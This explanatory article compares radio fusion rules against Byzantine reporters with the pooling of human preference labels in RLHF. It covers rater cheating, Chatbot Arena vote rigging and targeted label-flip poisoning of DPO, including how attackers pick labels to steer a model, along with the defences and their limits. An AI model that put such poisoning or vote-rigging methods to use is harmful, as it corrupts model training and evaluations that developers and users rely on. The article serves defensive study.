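# Combining feedback from many raters when a minority may report falsely: what the fusion rules of cooperative spectrum sensing can and cannot offer

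## What do spectrum sensing and preference labelling have in common?

In cooperative spectrum sensing, several radios each check whether a licensed channel is in use, and a central computer combines their reports into one decision. In preference labelling, which is used to train AI models, a person reads two responses to the same request and marks the better one, and developers fit a scoring model to many thousands of those marks. Both methods require drawing a sound conclusion from individually unreliable reports, a few of which may be deliberately false. Radio engineers have studied deliberate falsehood for well over a decade and have a set of formulas, called fusion rules, for limiting the damage. It is much less clear whether the same formulas would protect a model that learns from people.

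### The radio problem

Regulators license radio bands to particular users, and many of those bands sit idle most of the time. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, give this waste as the reason for cognitive radio, in which unlicensed devices use a band while its licensee is not transmitting. The licensee generally exchanges no signals with these devices, so each device has to detect for itself whether the band is in use.

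At any moment one of two hypotheses holds. In the notation of Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks*, a node (one reporting radio) receives a signal r(t) of this form:

- H0, channel idle: r(t) = n(t)
- H1, channel busy: r(t) = h(t) · P0(t) + n(t)

Here n(t) is noise in the node's own receiver, P0(t) is the licensee's transmission, and h(t) is the channel gain, meaning how much of the transmission reaches the node. The simplest detector squares a run of samples, adds them up and reports "busy" if the total passes a threshold. This method is called energy detection. It needs no prior knowledge of the licensee's signal, but it cannot distinguish a weak signal from a noisy receiver.

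Two probabilities describe a node's accuracy. The detection probability, Pd, is the chance that it reports "busy" when the channel is busy, and the false-alarm probability, Pf, is the chance that it reports "busy" when the channel is idle. A missed detection (probability 1 − Pd) leads the borrowers to transmit over the licensee, while a false alarm leaves a free channel unused. Lowering the threshold raises both Pd and Pf, so designers often cap Pf and then maximize Pd within that limit.

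The channel gain is the reason for using more than one radio. *Multiband Spectrum Access* (2014) gives an example in which a building stands between the licensee and one radio, so that radio finds the channel free while the licensee is transmitting. Another radio, which shares readings with a better-placed neighbour, detects the licensee and stays off the channel. The first radio is honest and its equipment works, but it is badly placed.

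In the centralised version of the scheme, every node sends its report to an aggregator, which radio papers call the fusion centre. A report may be one bit ("busy" or "idle"), the measured energy, or a rounded value of that energy. The fusion rule turns the reports into one decision, and the most familiar is a majority vote.

A made-up example shows what pooling buys. Take five nodes, each with Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1, and suppose their errors are independent. A majority vote then detects a busy channel about 94% of the time and raises a false alarm in about 0.9% of idle slots, which is far better than any one node manages. (Independence is generous: two nodes behind the same building will tend to miss together.)

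Zhang, Ding and colleagues describe two motives for a node to lie. A vandal wants to cause interference, so it reports "idle" when it senses a transmission, and the network then transmits over the licensee. An exploiter wants an idle channel for itself, so it reports "busy" when it senses nothing, and the other borrowers wait or move elsewhere. If one of the five nodes in the example always reports "idle", the detection rate falls from 94% to 82%. If it always reports "busy", the false alarm rate rises from 0.9% to about 5%. An attacker can also pursue both aims, depending on what it senses, and can lie only some of the time to avoid notice.

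The aggregator receives only the reports, not the motives behind them, and an honest node behind a building can also send a report that disagrees with the others. Zhang and colleagues observe in their 2015 survey that the ordinary uncertainty of sensing helps attackers to hide. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists radios that misreport because of random faults or a virus alongside the malicious and the greedy ones.

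### Why the false reporters are "Byzantine"

Technical papers call a false reporter "Byzantine". The term comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which describes several generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some are traitors, and the loyal ones must still agree on a common plan. Lamport later explained that he had first made the generals Albanian, and that he wanted a nationality that would not offend any readers.

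Under this definition, loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, while traitors "may do anything they wish". A designer who plans for Byzantine faults therefore cannot assume that a faulty part will fail at random or fail the same way twice. Work on sensor networks usually assumes more limited faults. In *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013), for instance, a Byzantine node falsifies its own data but cannot alter what honest nodes send.

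The generals paper is best known for showing that, with ordinary messages, the loyal generals can be sure of agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. This limit arises because the generals have no trusted centre, so a traitor can tell one colleague "attack" and another "retreat". The fraction does not apply to spectrum sensing or preference labelling when each node sends one report to one fusion centre, or each rater submits one label to one developer, because neither can then send conflicting messages to different recipients.

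### How preference labels train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the main use of preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

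A rater (a crowd worker, a contractor or a user) sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the answer to a plain choice before training. Professional workforces supply the labels for the most popular models. Ordinary users supply some too, because chat applications sometimes show two versions of an answer and ask which is better, or offer a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

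The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assigns each response i a score sᵢ and supposes that

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction.

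A reward model is typically a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, the response's score. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the responses raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It does this by lowering the average of a penalty computed for each label, −log P(chosen beats rejected).

Suppose the reward model scores response A two points above response B. Under the formula, a label favouring A has a loss of 0.13 and widens the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.12. A label favouring B has a loss of 2.13 and narrows the gap with a gradient of magnitude 0.88, about seven times as large. These values are the same whether the rater who chose B has noticed a real flaw in A or is lying.

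In the last step, the language model writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. No rater has seen most of these responses, so the reward model has to generalise from the raters' choices. This is one way it differs from a fusion centre, which decides whether one channel is busy in one time slot and then starts again.

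Most people who use the Bradley-Terry model know it is a convenient simplification. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a local approximation, not a claim that human values lie on a single scale. The choice of formula matters more when raters disagree with one another. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling their comparisons yields a score that depends on which people the developer sampled and how the training procedure combines their answers, rather than a neutral "human preference". Ordinary reward-model training can thus be read as a fusion rule that gives every label the same weight, regardless of who sent it.

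### The two problems side by side

No published study appears to have tested the radio fusion rules on preference labels. However, Vempaty, Varshney and Varshney (2013), in *Reliable Crowdsourcing for Multi-Class Labeling using Coding Theory*, adapted a fusion method from sensor networks to paid crowd work because the two problems are "structurally similar". The table compares spectrum sensing with preference labelling on the points that matter for a fusion rule.

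| | Spectrum sensing | Preference labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Whether the channel is busy or idle | Which response is better, if either is |
| Reporter | A node | A rater |
| Report | One bit, or a measured energy | A choice between two responses, sometimes with a strength |
| Repeated observation | The same question in every time slot | A new question with every comparison |
| Identity of reporters | Usually stable from slot to slot | Known to an employer, uncertain for app users, often missing from public datasets |
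| Later check of the truth | Partial, from what happens when the network transmits | Available for some tasks, such as mathematics; otherwise rare |
| Number of reports per item | One from every node | Often one; two to five in some datasets |
| Source of honest error | Noise, fading, obstacles, faulty equipment | Haste, misreading, missing knowledge |

The first practical requirement is knowing who sent each report, because reporters can't be weighted by their record without it. Vempaty and colleagues identify this as the important difference between sensors and crowds, since an engineer can measure the reliability of a particular sensor, but crowd workers are anonymous. A company that hires its own raters can keep their names on file, but someone who downloads a public dataset may have no way to identify the raters. Jha (2026) set out to compare groups of raters across four collections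 of human judgments in *Whose Gold?*, but one of them, HelpSteer2, came with combined scores and no record of who had given them.

Even when raters are identified, a rater's track record is less informative than a radio's. A radio node repeats the same measurement, so if it doesn't move, its past accuracy is a fair guide to its future accuracy. A rater may compare two pieces of code in the morning and two pieces of medical advice in the afternoon, and being careful with code is weak evidence of medical knowledge.

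Checking the answer afterwards is hard in both fields. The borrowing network never learns the licensee's state directly, but it can infer something about it from its own transmissions. Zhang, Song and colleagues cite a defence that uses this feedback to find inconsistent sensors. Preference labelling offers less feedback of this kind. A program can check a mathematical answer, or whether each sentence of a poem begins with the required letter. But *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that most comparisons have no ground-truth label to check the rater's choice against, and that the traditional methods of monitoring annotators do not apply.

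Two of the differences go deeper than these, because the radio rules take the opposite for granted.

**A channel has one true state at a given place and time, but a preference question may have no correct answer.** Lambert contrasts asking which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better with asking who the president of the United States is. Some labelling tasks are closer to the factual question. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes DeepMind researchers asking raters whether a response had broken a stated rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, which is fairly close to detecting a signal. But much labelling is more like judging the poems. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, Jha found that the two experts who judged the same pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Honest disagreement about values or context can produce such a split without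 anyone being wrong.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have no settled preference to find and make up an answer on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent raters from their data flipped the majority verdict on whether a text was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

Lamport and colleagues observe in the generals paper that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. Raters often split almost evenly, so a few false reporters can swing many comparisons. Each swung comparison may be harmless on its own, but a thousand swung in the same direction would teach the reward model a preference that the honest raters do not share.

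It also makes disagreement a poor sign of bad faith. Anthropic's researchers acted on that view in 2022 work discussed in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. They did not filter raters by how much they agreed with others, and banned only a small number who supplied very poor data. They hoped that variety would help about as much as stricter checking.

**All the nodes report on the same time slot, but many preference comparisons are judged by only one person each.** A fusion centre with twenty nodes has twenty answers to one question and can check which of them differ from the rest. Preference datasets seldom allow this. In PRISM, another collection that Jha examined, each conversation belongs to one participant, so no two people rate the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two labels per comparison and had to discard most of one dataset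 because most of its pairs had only one labeller.

Two exceptions are MultiPref, which has four raters for each pair, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) draws on both. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses MultiPref, but keeps only one of the four labels, chosen at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

When each comparison has only one label, a majority vote or a median returns that label, so a developer can judge raters only by their records across different items. MultiPref's 227 raters supplied an average of about 184 labels each, which is plenty for judging a person. But if only one of the four labels on each comparison is kept, no two raters have answered the same question, and the developer can compare them only with a model that predicts how one rater would have answered another's questions.

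## How common is false feedback, and what does it do to a trained model?

Nobody appears to have measured how many of the preference labels behind commercial models are false. Reporters have documented plenty of careless work and a fair amount of cheating by raters who wanted to be paid for doing very little. There is much less evidence that anyone has falsified labels to change a model's behaviour. These three cases need to be separated because careless mistakes tend to cancel out, while labels falsified to change a model's behaviour all push it in the same direction.

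### Documented cases

Carelessness often results from working conditions, so a label may be wrong even though no one lied. Fortune (2023) reported the complaints of six Google contract workers who had to assess chatbot answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. They had no specific expertise in these subjects, and some tasks had deadlines as short as three minutes.

Volunteers can be careless too. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, users compare responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Surge AI examined 500 of these votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells data labelling, so it has a commercial reason to criticise free votes. The rate is still high, since Surge would have disagreed with about half the votes if users had chosen at random on a plain two-way choice. Surge says voters are swayed by bold headings, bullet points and emojis. If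 that is right, these errors don't cancel out, and a model trained on the votes would learn to use more of this formatting.

The best-known account of cheating for pay concerns Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data to AI developers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells an Inc. magazine investigation into a Scale programme meant to supply expert work for Google's models. According to internal documents, contributors filled the programme with gibberish, incorrect information and machine-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager said that the company had once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single team. Some people whom Scale caught came back using a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Scale disputed the story and said it removed spam before customers received anything. Much of this work was writing rather than choosing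 between two responses, and Landymore does not report what share of labels was affected.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes publicly accessible Scale spreadsheets that marked individual contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and listed some as mistakenly banned.

Raters who cheat by clicking at random do less harm than you might expect. On a two-way choice, about half of their clicks will be right, so if they supply 20% of the labels, only about 10% of all labels will be wrong as a result. These errors also don't favour any particular kind of response.

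The best evidence on deliberate steering again comes from demonstrations on Chatbot Arena. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that about a thousand votes could change the ranking in an offline copy of the site without bot protection or other defences. The site hides the models' names until the user has voted, but the researchers could tell which model had written a reply more than 95% of the time. They then worked with the site's developers on countermeasures. In experiments on about 1.7 million past votes, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* found that hundreds of votes, less than 0.06% of that total, could change the ranking.

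People can profit from a false ranking by betting on it. In mid-2026 Struct, which displays trading on prediction markets, listed three questions about the next Claude Mythos model's first score on the Arena leaderboard, with a combined trading volume of about $311,000. One anonymous poster has claimed to have rigged votes and profited from bets of this kind. Arena's operators answered that their filters catch such votes, and the public record doesn't settle who was right.

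There seems to be no publicly documented case of raters steering a commercial model through its training labels. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a rater who did it competently would look like one with slightly unusual tastes, and a company that caught such a rater would have little reason to announce it.

### What flipped labels do to a model

With so few real cases to study, researchers take a dataset, reverse some of its labels and train on the result. Most of them use direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that does without a separate reward model. DPO computes a response's score from the language model itself:

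score = β · log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

The constant β sets how far the model may drift from its starting point. The scores then go into the same Bradley-Terry loss that reward models use.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on two datasets with up to 40% of the labels reversed. They chose which labels to reverse with a small formula based on features such as response length, so the errors fell on particular kinds of comparison rather than evenly at random. They then measured how often the trained model gave the right response the higher score on clean test data.

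On UltraFeedback, this accuracy fell from 68% with no added flips to 62% with 10% flipped and 52% with 40% flipped, barely better than guessing. On HH_Golden, where the good and bad responses are much easier to tell apart, it fell from 99% to 59%.

The effect on the model's writing was less regular. On HH_Golden, the trained model's responses beat the starting model's 87% of the time with clean labels, but only 34% of the time when a tenth of the labels were wrong, so skipping preference training would have been better. On UltraFeedback, the win rate fell from 67% to 60% to 56%, then rose to about 65% at the two highest flip rates, even as accuracy kept falling. Another language model judged the responses, so part of the pattern may reflect the judge's biases. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which raising the flip rate by 10% could cut the win rate by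 30%. The results on the two datasets suggest that the size of the drop depends heavily on the data.

These flips depended on the content of the comparisons, but nobody chose them to produce a particular model. Several groups, including Wu and colleagues in 2025, have run experiments in which an attacker chooses false feedback for that purpose. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives a theory for the case in which the attacker can only reverse existing labels. The theory starts from the fact that, under this loss, the two possible labels for a comparison pull in opposite directions with strengths that always add up to 1, such as 0.12 and 0.88 in the earlier example of a two-point lead. In a sufficiently simple model, reversing a given label therefore shifts the training signal by a fixed amount whatever the model has learned so far, so an attacker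 can calculate the effect in advance.

In one test on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), drawn from Reddit, researchers reversed seven of 50 labels. The resulting model was 0.224 from the one trained on clean labels, measured by adding up the differences in the probabilities they assign. It was only 0.012 from the model the attacker wanted, but the researchers had defined that target as the model that seven particular reversals would produce. They showed that an attacker can find the right seven labels to reverse, not that reversing seven labels can produce any model an attacker wants.

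Yang and colleagues proved that the number of label flips an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to how strongly the clean labels pull the model away from the attacker's goal. The effects of flips on closely related comparisons can add up in full, but a hundred flips on comparisons with nothing in common can have at most about ten times the effect of one. An attacker who adds new comparisons has to add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset, according to work by Nika and colleagues cited in the same paper.

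In a larger experiment, the same researchers compared chosen label flips with random ones. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, trained on 160,000 SHP comparisons and reversed 48,000 of them (30%) in each of three ways. They measured the result as a divergence from the model trained on clean labels, where zero means identical behaviour. Random flips gave 0.041. Flipping the comparisons with the greatest individual influence gave 0.155, and flips aimed at a chosen target gave 0.289, about seven times the divergence from random flips.

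These numbers may not carry over to a real labelling operation. The model in the main experiments is a set of 384 adjustable weights on top of a frozen text encoder, and it ranks ready-made responses instead of writing its own. The attacker could also reverse any label in the dataset, whereas a rater can falsify only the comparisons they are given. If each rater gave 184 labels, the MultiPref average, the dataset would need about 870 raters, and 261 of them would have to lie every time to produce 48,000 false labels. They still could not choose which 48,000 labels to falsify. The targeted result therefore applies to someone who can edit the stored file, or to raters who can pick their own tasks. The researchers call 30% a severe stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are.

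### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who has only one label per comparison and no record of who gave it can't use majority votes or rater histories, but can still correct for wrong labels by knowing roughly what share of them are wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, introduced this correction for language models.

Write L(w,l) for the ordinary loss when the label names w as the winner and l as the loser, and let e be the chance that any given label has been reversed. Replace the ordinary loss with

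C(w,l) = [(1 − e) L(w,l) − e L(l,w)] / (1 − 2e)

If w is the honest winner, the developer sees the label (w,l) with probability 1 − e and the label (l,w) with probability e. The average corrected loss is therefore

(1 − e) C(w,l) + e C(l,w)
= [((1 − e)² − e²) L(w,l) + (e(1 − e) − e(1 − e)) L(l,w)] / (1 − 2e) = L(w,l)

The second bracket is zero, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, which cancels the denominator. So, on average, training on the noisy labels with C is the same as training on clean labels with L.

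In the earlier example of a two-point lead, the ordinary losses are 0.13 and 2.13. With e = 0.3, the corrected losses are −1.37 and 3.63. Their average, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, is 0.13, the ordinary loss for the honest label.

The cost is in how widely those values scatter. The two corrected losses differ by the original difference divided by 1 − 2e, so the variance from flipping is

e(1 − e) / (1 − 2e)² × [L(w,l) − L(l,w)]²

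The factor in front is 0.14 when a tenth of the labels are wrong, 1.3 at three-tenths, 6 at four-tenths and about 25 at 45%. To average this noise down to the same level, a developer facing a 45% flip rate would need roughly 176 times as many labels as one facing 10%. At exactly one half the formula divides by zero, as it should, because each label is then a coin toss. (The same limit appears in sensor networks as the blinding fraction.)

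*Provably Robust DPO* reports that the corrected loss held up better than ordinary DPO on a film-review task and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset. The larger SHP experiment supports this result, provided the flips are random. With e set to the true flip rate of 30%, the corrected loss reduced the divergence from 0.041 to 0.010.

The developer still needs a value for e, and the labels alone are a poor source for it. Suppose that across many similar comparisons 70% of labels favour the more cautious response. The same data would result if honest raters were split 70 to 30 and nobody lied, if they were split 75 to 25 and a tenth of the labels were reversed, or if they all preferred caution and 30% of the labels were reversed.

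### When the flips are concentrated

The proof needs every label to have the same chance of being wrong. Suppose that one-third of a dataset concerns a particular company's products, that 90% of the labels there are reversed, and that the rest of the dataset is clean. The overall flip rate is 30%, so a developer who sets e = 0.3 has the average exactly right. If q is the flip rate within some part of the data, the same algebra gives an average corrected loss there of

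[(1 − e − q) L(w,l) + (q − e) L(l,w)] / (1 − 2e)

For the attacked third, the corrected loss averages −0.5 L(w,l) + 1.5 L(l,w), while the ordinary loss would average 0.1 L(w,l) + 0.9 L(l,w). Training on the ordinary loss would settle with the model giving the honest winner a 10% chance. Training on the corrected loss doesn't settle, because both terms push the false winner's score up relative to the honest winner's, and the gap widens until training ends or some other limit stops it. The correction assumes that random errors have diluted the local majority answer, so it strengthens that answer even though it is false here.

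The SHP results fit this account. When the most influential comparisons were flipped, the model trained with the corrected loss had a divergence of 0.304 from the clean model, about twice that of ordinary DPO. Under the targeted flips, its divergence was 1.079, nearly four times that of ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues used the true flip rate in both cases, so a bad estimate of e cannot explain these results. They attribute the targeted failure to a violation of the assumption that flips are random and independent.

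A false majority of that kind is hard to arrange if the developer assigns comparisons at random. But even without one, the pooled correction can fail when lying is concentrated on one topic. Suppose 30% of raters lie, but only about a topic that makes up 5% of the comparisons. The overall flip rate is then 1.5%. Correcting for that rate lowers the effective share of false labels on the topic only from 30% to 29.4%.

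### Losses that drop the random-flip assumption

One way forward is to let the flip rate vary from comparison to comparison. Xu and colleagues do this by training a second, much smaller model that estimates each label's chance of being reversed. It can use the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is, and how far apart the main model scores them. If p is the probability that the main model gives to the observed label and ε is the estimated chance of a flip, the loss becomes

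−log[(1 − ε) p + ε (1 − p)]

When ε is one half the label has no influence, and above one half it counts in the opposite direction. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean UltraFeedback test data for Pythia-1B.

| Labels reversed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Corrected for one fixed flip rate | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
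| Flip rate estimated per comparison | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

The fixed-rate correction helps at lower flip rates, but when 40% of the labels are flipped it does worse than no correction. The per-comparison version is hardly affected by the flipped labels. Its gain carried over to larger models. With 40% flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79% accuracy with it against 65% with ordinary DPO, and Mistral-7B reached 78% against 62%.

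These are big improvements, but the test suited the method. A logistic formula on content features decided which labels to reverse, and the defence used the same kind of formula. The researchers did handicap the defence by letting it use only length in these tests. Length would be little help in catching someone who lies about one company's products.

The method's guarantees also look circular. The main model recovers the right preferences if the flip estimates are accurate, and the flip estimates converge quickly if the main model is already right. In practice, the researchers trained the main model for a while before fitting the flip estimates to it. On HH_Golden with a fifth of the labels reversed, accuracy was between 97% and 99% with this warm-up and between 77% and 85% without it. An attacker whose labels dominate the early training would presumably spoil the warm-up, though the paper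 doesn't test this.

Yang and colleagues take a more pessimistic approach. Their trimming method deletes the comparisons that would do the most damage if flipped, whether or not anyone has flipped them. It deletes up to the largest number that the developer thinks could have been flipped. They also tried regularisation, a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point. The table shows divergence from the clean model on the 160,000 SHP comparisons, so lower is better. WDPO is an existing loss designed for cases where the people a model serves differ from those who labelled its data.

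| Method | No flips | Random, 30% | Most influential, 30% | Targeted, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Fixed-rate correction | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularisation | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and regularisation | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

No row wins everywhere. Trimming works extremely well when the attacker has flipped exactly the comparisons it deletes. Against the targeted attack it deleted only 42% of the false labels, threw out a lot of honest ones, and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. (Its zero in the first column assumes that the developer knows there are no flips. If the developer wrongly prepares for 48,000, the divergence is 0.018.)

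The methods that did best against the targeted attack all keep the model near where it started, and the design of the test favours them. The starting model was halfway between the clean result and the attacker's goal, so staying near the start also limits movement towards that goal. It limits learning from honest raters too, which is why the rows for these methods are well above zero even when nobody has lied.

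That drawback matters more when attacks are small. In a further test with 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets, the regularised methods beat ordinary DPO when 20% or 30% of the labels were targeted flips. When only 5% were flipped, they ended two to three times as far from the clean model as ordinary DPO did. Developers who suspect that only a few labels in a hundred are false could easily do more harm with this defence than the false labels would.

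### What names would add

All of these methods use only the comparisons. They cannot represent which labels came from the same person, and that information can be very useful.

Suppose three raters in ten always reverse their honest judgment and the other seven never err. If the developer doesn't know which rater gave each label, it has to correct for a 30% flip rate across all of them, which adds variance. If it does know, and has some way to learn each rater's habits, it can use a separate e for each rater. For the seven honest raters e is 0, and the corrected loss is the ordinary loss. For the three liars e is 1, and the formula reduces to L(l,w), the ordinary loss with the reversed label corrected. This removes the noise from flipping and makes the liars' labels as useful as the honest raters' labels.

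With real raters, a developer would have to estimate each person's flip rate from a limited record, which is what trust weights are used for in radio networks. Raters who lie selectively are even harder to detect. A rater who gives 184 labels and lies on ten of them, all about one company, has an overall flip rate of about 5%, and many honest but hurried raters would have a higher one. If the labels carry names, the developer can search for people whose labels differ from everyone else's on only one subject.

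## How large a share of false reporters can any rule withstand?

Knowing who sent each label helps a developer find false reporters only while there are enough honest raters to compare them with. Radio engineers have worked out the largest share of false reporters a rule can withstand in a simple case, where the aggregator receives anonymous one-bit reports and has to choose between two states. That share is one half when false reporters are as well informed as honest ones, and lower when they know more. A more general argument shows that no rule using reports alone can withstand a share above one half, even if it knows who sent each report and has long records of their past reports. For preference labels, honest raters have to be the majority on each topic separately, so false reporters who are a small minority overall can still exceed the limit on a single topic.

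### The blinding fraction

*Distributed Inference with M-ary Quantized Data in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks* (Nadendla, Han and Varshney, 2013) describes two earlier assumptions about what false reporters know. Marano, Matta and Tong (2009) assumed that false reporters know the true state of the channel. Rawat, Anand and colleagues (2011), in *Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in the Presence of Byzantine Attacks*, assumed that false reporters know only what their own receivers pick up, which is usually more realistic.

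Call the share of false reporters a, and let H mark the detection and false-alarm probabilities of honest nodes and B those of false ones. A false reporter that reverses every reading reports "busy" with probability 1 − Pd_B when the channel is busy and 1 − Pf_B when it is idle. The aggregator can't tell which kind of node sent a given report, so it receives "busy" with these probabilities:

- channel busy: (1 − a) Pd_H + a (1 − Pd_B)
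- channel idle: (1 − a) Pf_H + a (1 − Pf_B)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

(1 − a)(Pd_H − Pf_H) − a (Pd_B − Pf_B)

The aggregator can learn about the channel only through this difference. It reaches zero at the blinding fraction:

a_blind = (Pd_H − Pf_H) / [(Pd_B − Pf_B) + (Pd_H − Pf_H)]

If every node has Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1, as in the earlier five-node example, the blinding fraction is 0.7/1.4, or one half. At that fraction, half the reports are "busy" on average, whether the channel is busy or idle.

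The radio papers usually state this condition as a Kullback-Leibler divergence of zero. For a report u, the divergence is

D = Σ P(u | H0) · log [P(u | H0) / P(u | H1)]

This is the average strength of the evidence that one report provides against H1 when H0 is true. It is zero only if every possible report is equally likely under both hypotheses. In that case, if the aggregator starts with a 30% probability that the channel is busy, Bayes' rule still gives 30% after a million reports.

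The divergence D also measures how much an aggregator loses before it goes blind. Nadendla and colleagues note that, with false alarms capped, the chance of a missed detection shrinks exponentially with the number of nodes, at a rate equal to D. For nodes with Pd = 0.8 and Pf = 0.1, D is 1.15 with no false reporters, 0.37 when they make up 20% and 0.04 when they make up 40%. A network with 40% false reporters would therefore need about 29 times as many nodes as one with none to make missed detections equally rare.

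*Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* proves that the limit of one half holds for a network of any size, provided all nodes sense equally well. The proof assumes that the aggregator knows what share of the nodes is false, but not which ones. The paper also covers nodes that lie only some of the time. If false reporters reverse a "busy" reading with probability x and an "idle" reading with probability y, the aggregator can learn nothing from the reports when the false share of the network, a, equals 1/(x + y). Nodes that reverse four in five readings of each kind would have to make up 62.5% of the network to have this effect. Nodes that always report "idle" have x = 1 and y = 0, so they would have to make up the entire network.

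### Raters who are right three times in four

The numbers for preference labels that follow are arithmetic on invented raters, not measurements. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better and that honest raters pick it 75% of the time. If 20% of raters reverse their own judgment, a random label is right

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%

of the time. The lead over a coin toss has shrunk from 25 points to 15. The number of labels a developer needs for a given reliability grows roughly with the inverse square of that lead, so it needs (25/15)², or about 2.8, times as many. (An exact calculation of how fast a majority vote's error rate falls gives a slightly higher figure, just over 3.)

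Zhang, Ding and colleagues point out that a smaller number of false reporters can blind a network if they share their readings, because they then know better which answer to contradict. A majority of five independent judgments is right about 90% of the time, so if each false rater gathers five and reports the opposite of the majority, the blinding fraction falls from 50% to 39%. If the false raters know which response is better, the fraction falls to one third.

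The table gives the share of all labels that are correct, followed by how many times more labels the developer needs than if everyone were honest.

| Share of false raters | Reverse their own judgment | Pool five judgments first | Know the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70%, 1.6 times | 69%, 1.8 times | 67.5%, 2 times |
| 20% | 65%, 2.8 times | 62%, 4.3 times | 60%, 6.3 times |
| 30% | 60%, 6.3 times | 56%, 20 times | 52.5%, 100 times |
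| Blinding fraction | 50% | 39% | 33% |

Well-informed liars can blind the developer with much smaller numbers when comparisons are difficult. If honest raters are right only 55% of the time, false raters who know the answer need to make up just 9% of the total. If honest raters are right 90% of the time, the false raters need 44%. Liars who are exactly as accurate as the honest raters need half of the total, whatever that accuracy is.

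A majority vote can also fail while the labels still carry information. Suppose a quarter of the honest raters choose the worse response by mistake, and the false raters always choose whichever response flatters a certain company. When the flattering response is worse, it still wins the vote if false raters exceed a third of the total. With 40% false raters, it gets 85% of the votes when it is better and 55% when it is worse. A developer who knew the share of false raters and the company they favoured could require 70% of the votes before accepting the flattering response, but a developer would rarely know either.

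### The most damaging way to lie

In a paper from October 2025, Zhang, Song and colleagues tested whether better radio equipment makes a network harder to blind. They simulated networks of about ten nodes, each with several antennas, assisted by a panel of small reflectors that redirects radio waves. The reports passed through a chain of relays that could corrupt them.

When fewer than half the nodes were false, reversing every reading did the most damage. Above half, it no longer did, because whoever ran the aggregator could reverse the reports back if they knew about the attack. The most damaging attacks then satisfied a(x + y) = 1, where a is the share of false nodes and x and y are their probabilities of reversing each of the two possible readings. If 80% of the nodes are false, for example, they can reverse each reading with probability 0.625.

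When 80% of the nodes were false and followed the best strategy, the error rate stayed near 50% no matter how many antennas or nodes the researchers added. The same additions clearly reduced errors when there were no false reports. The researchers conclude that the damage depends mainly on the share of false nodes and much less on the state of the radio channels. An attacker doesn't need to measure those channels or know the fusion rule.

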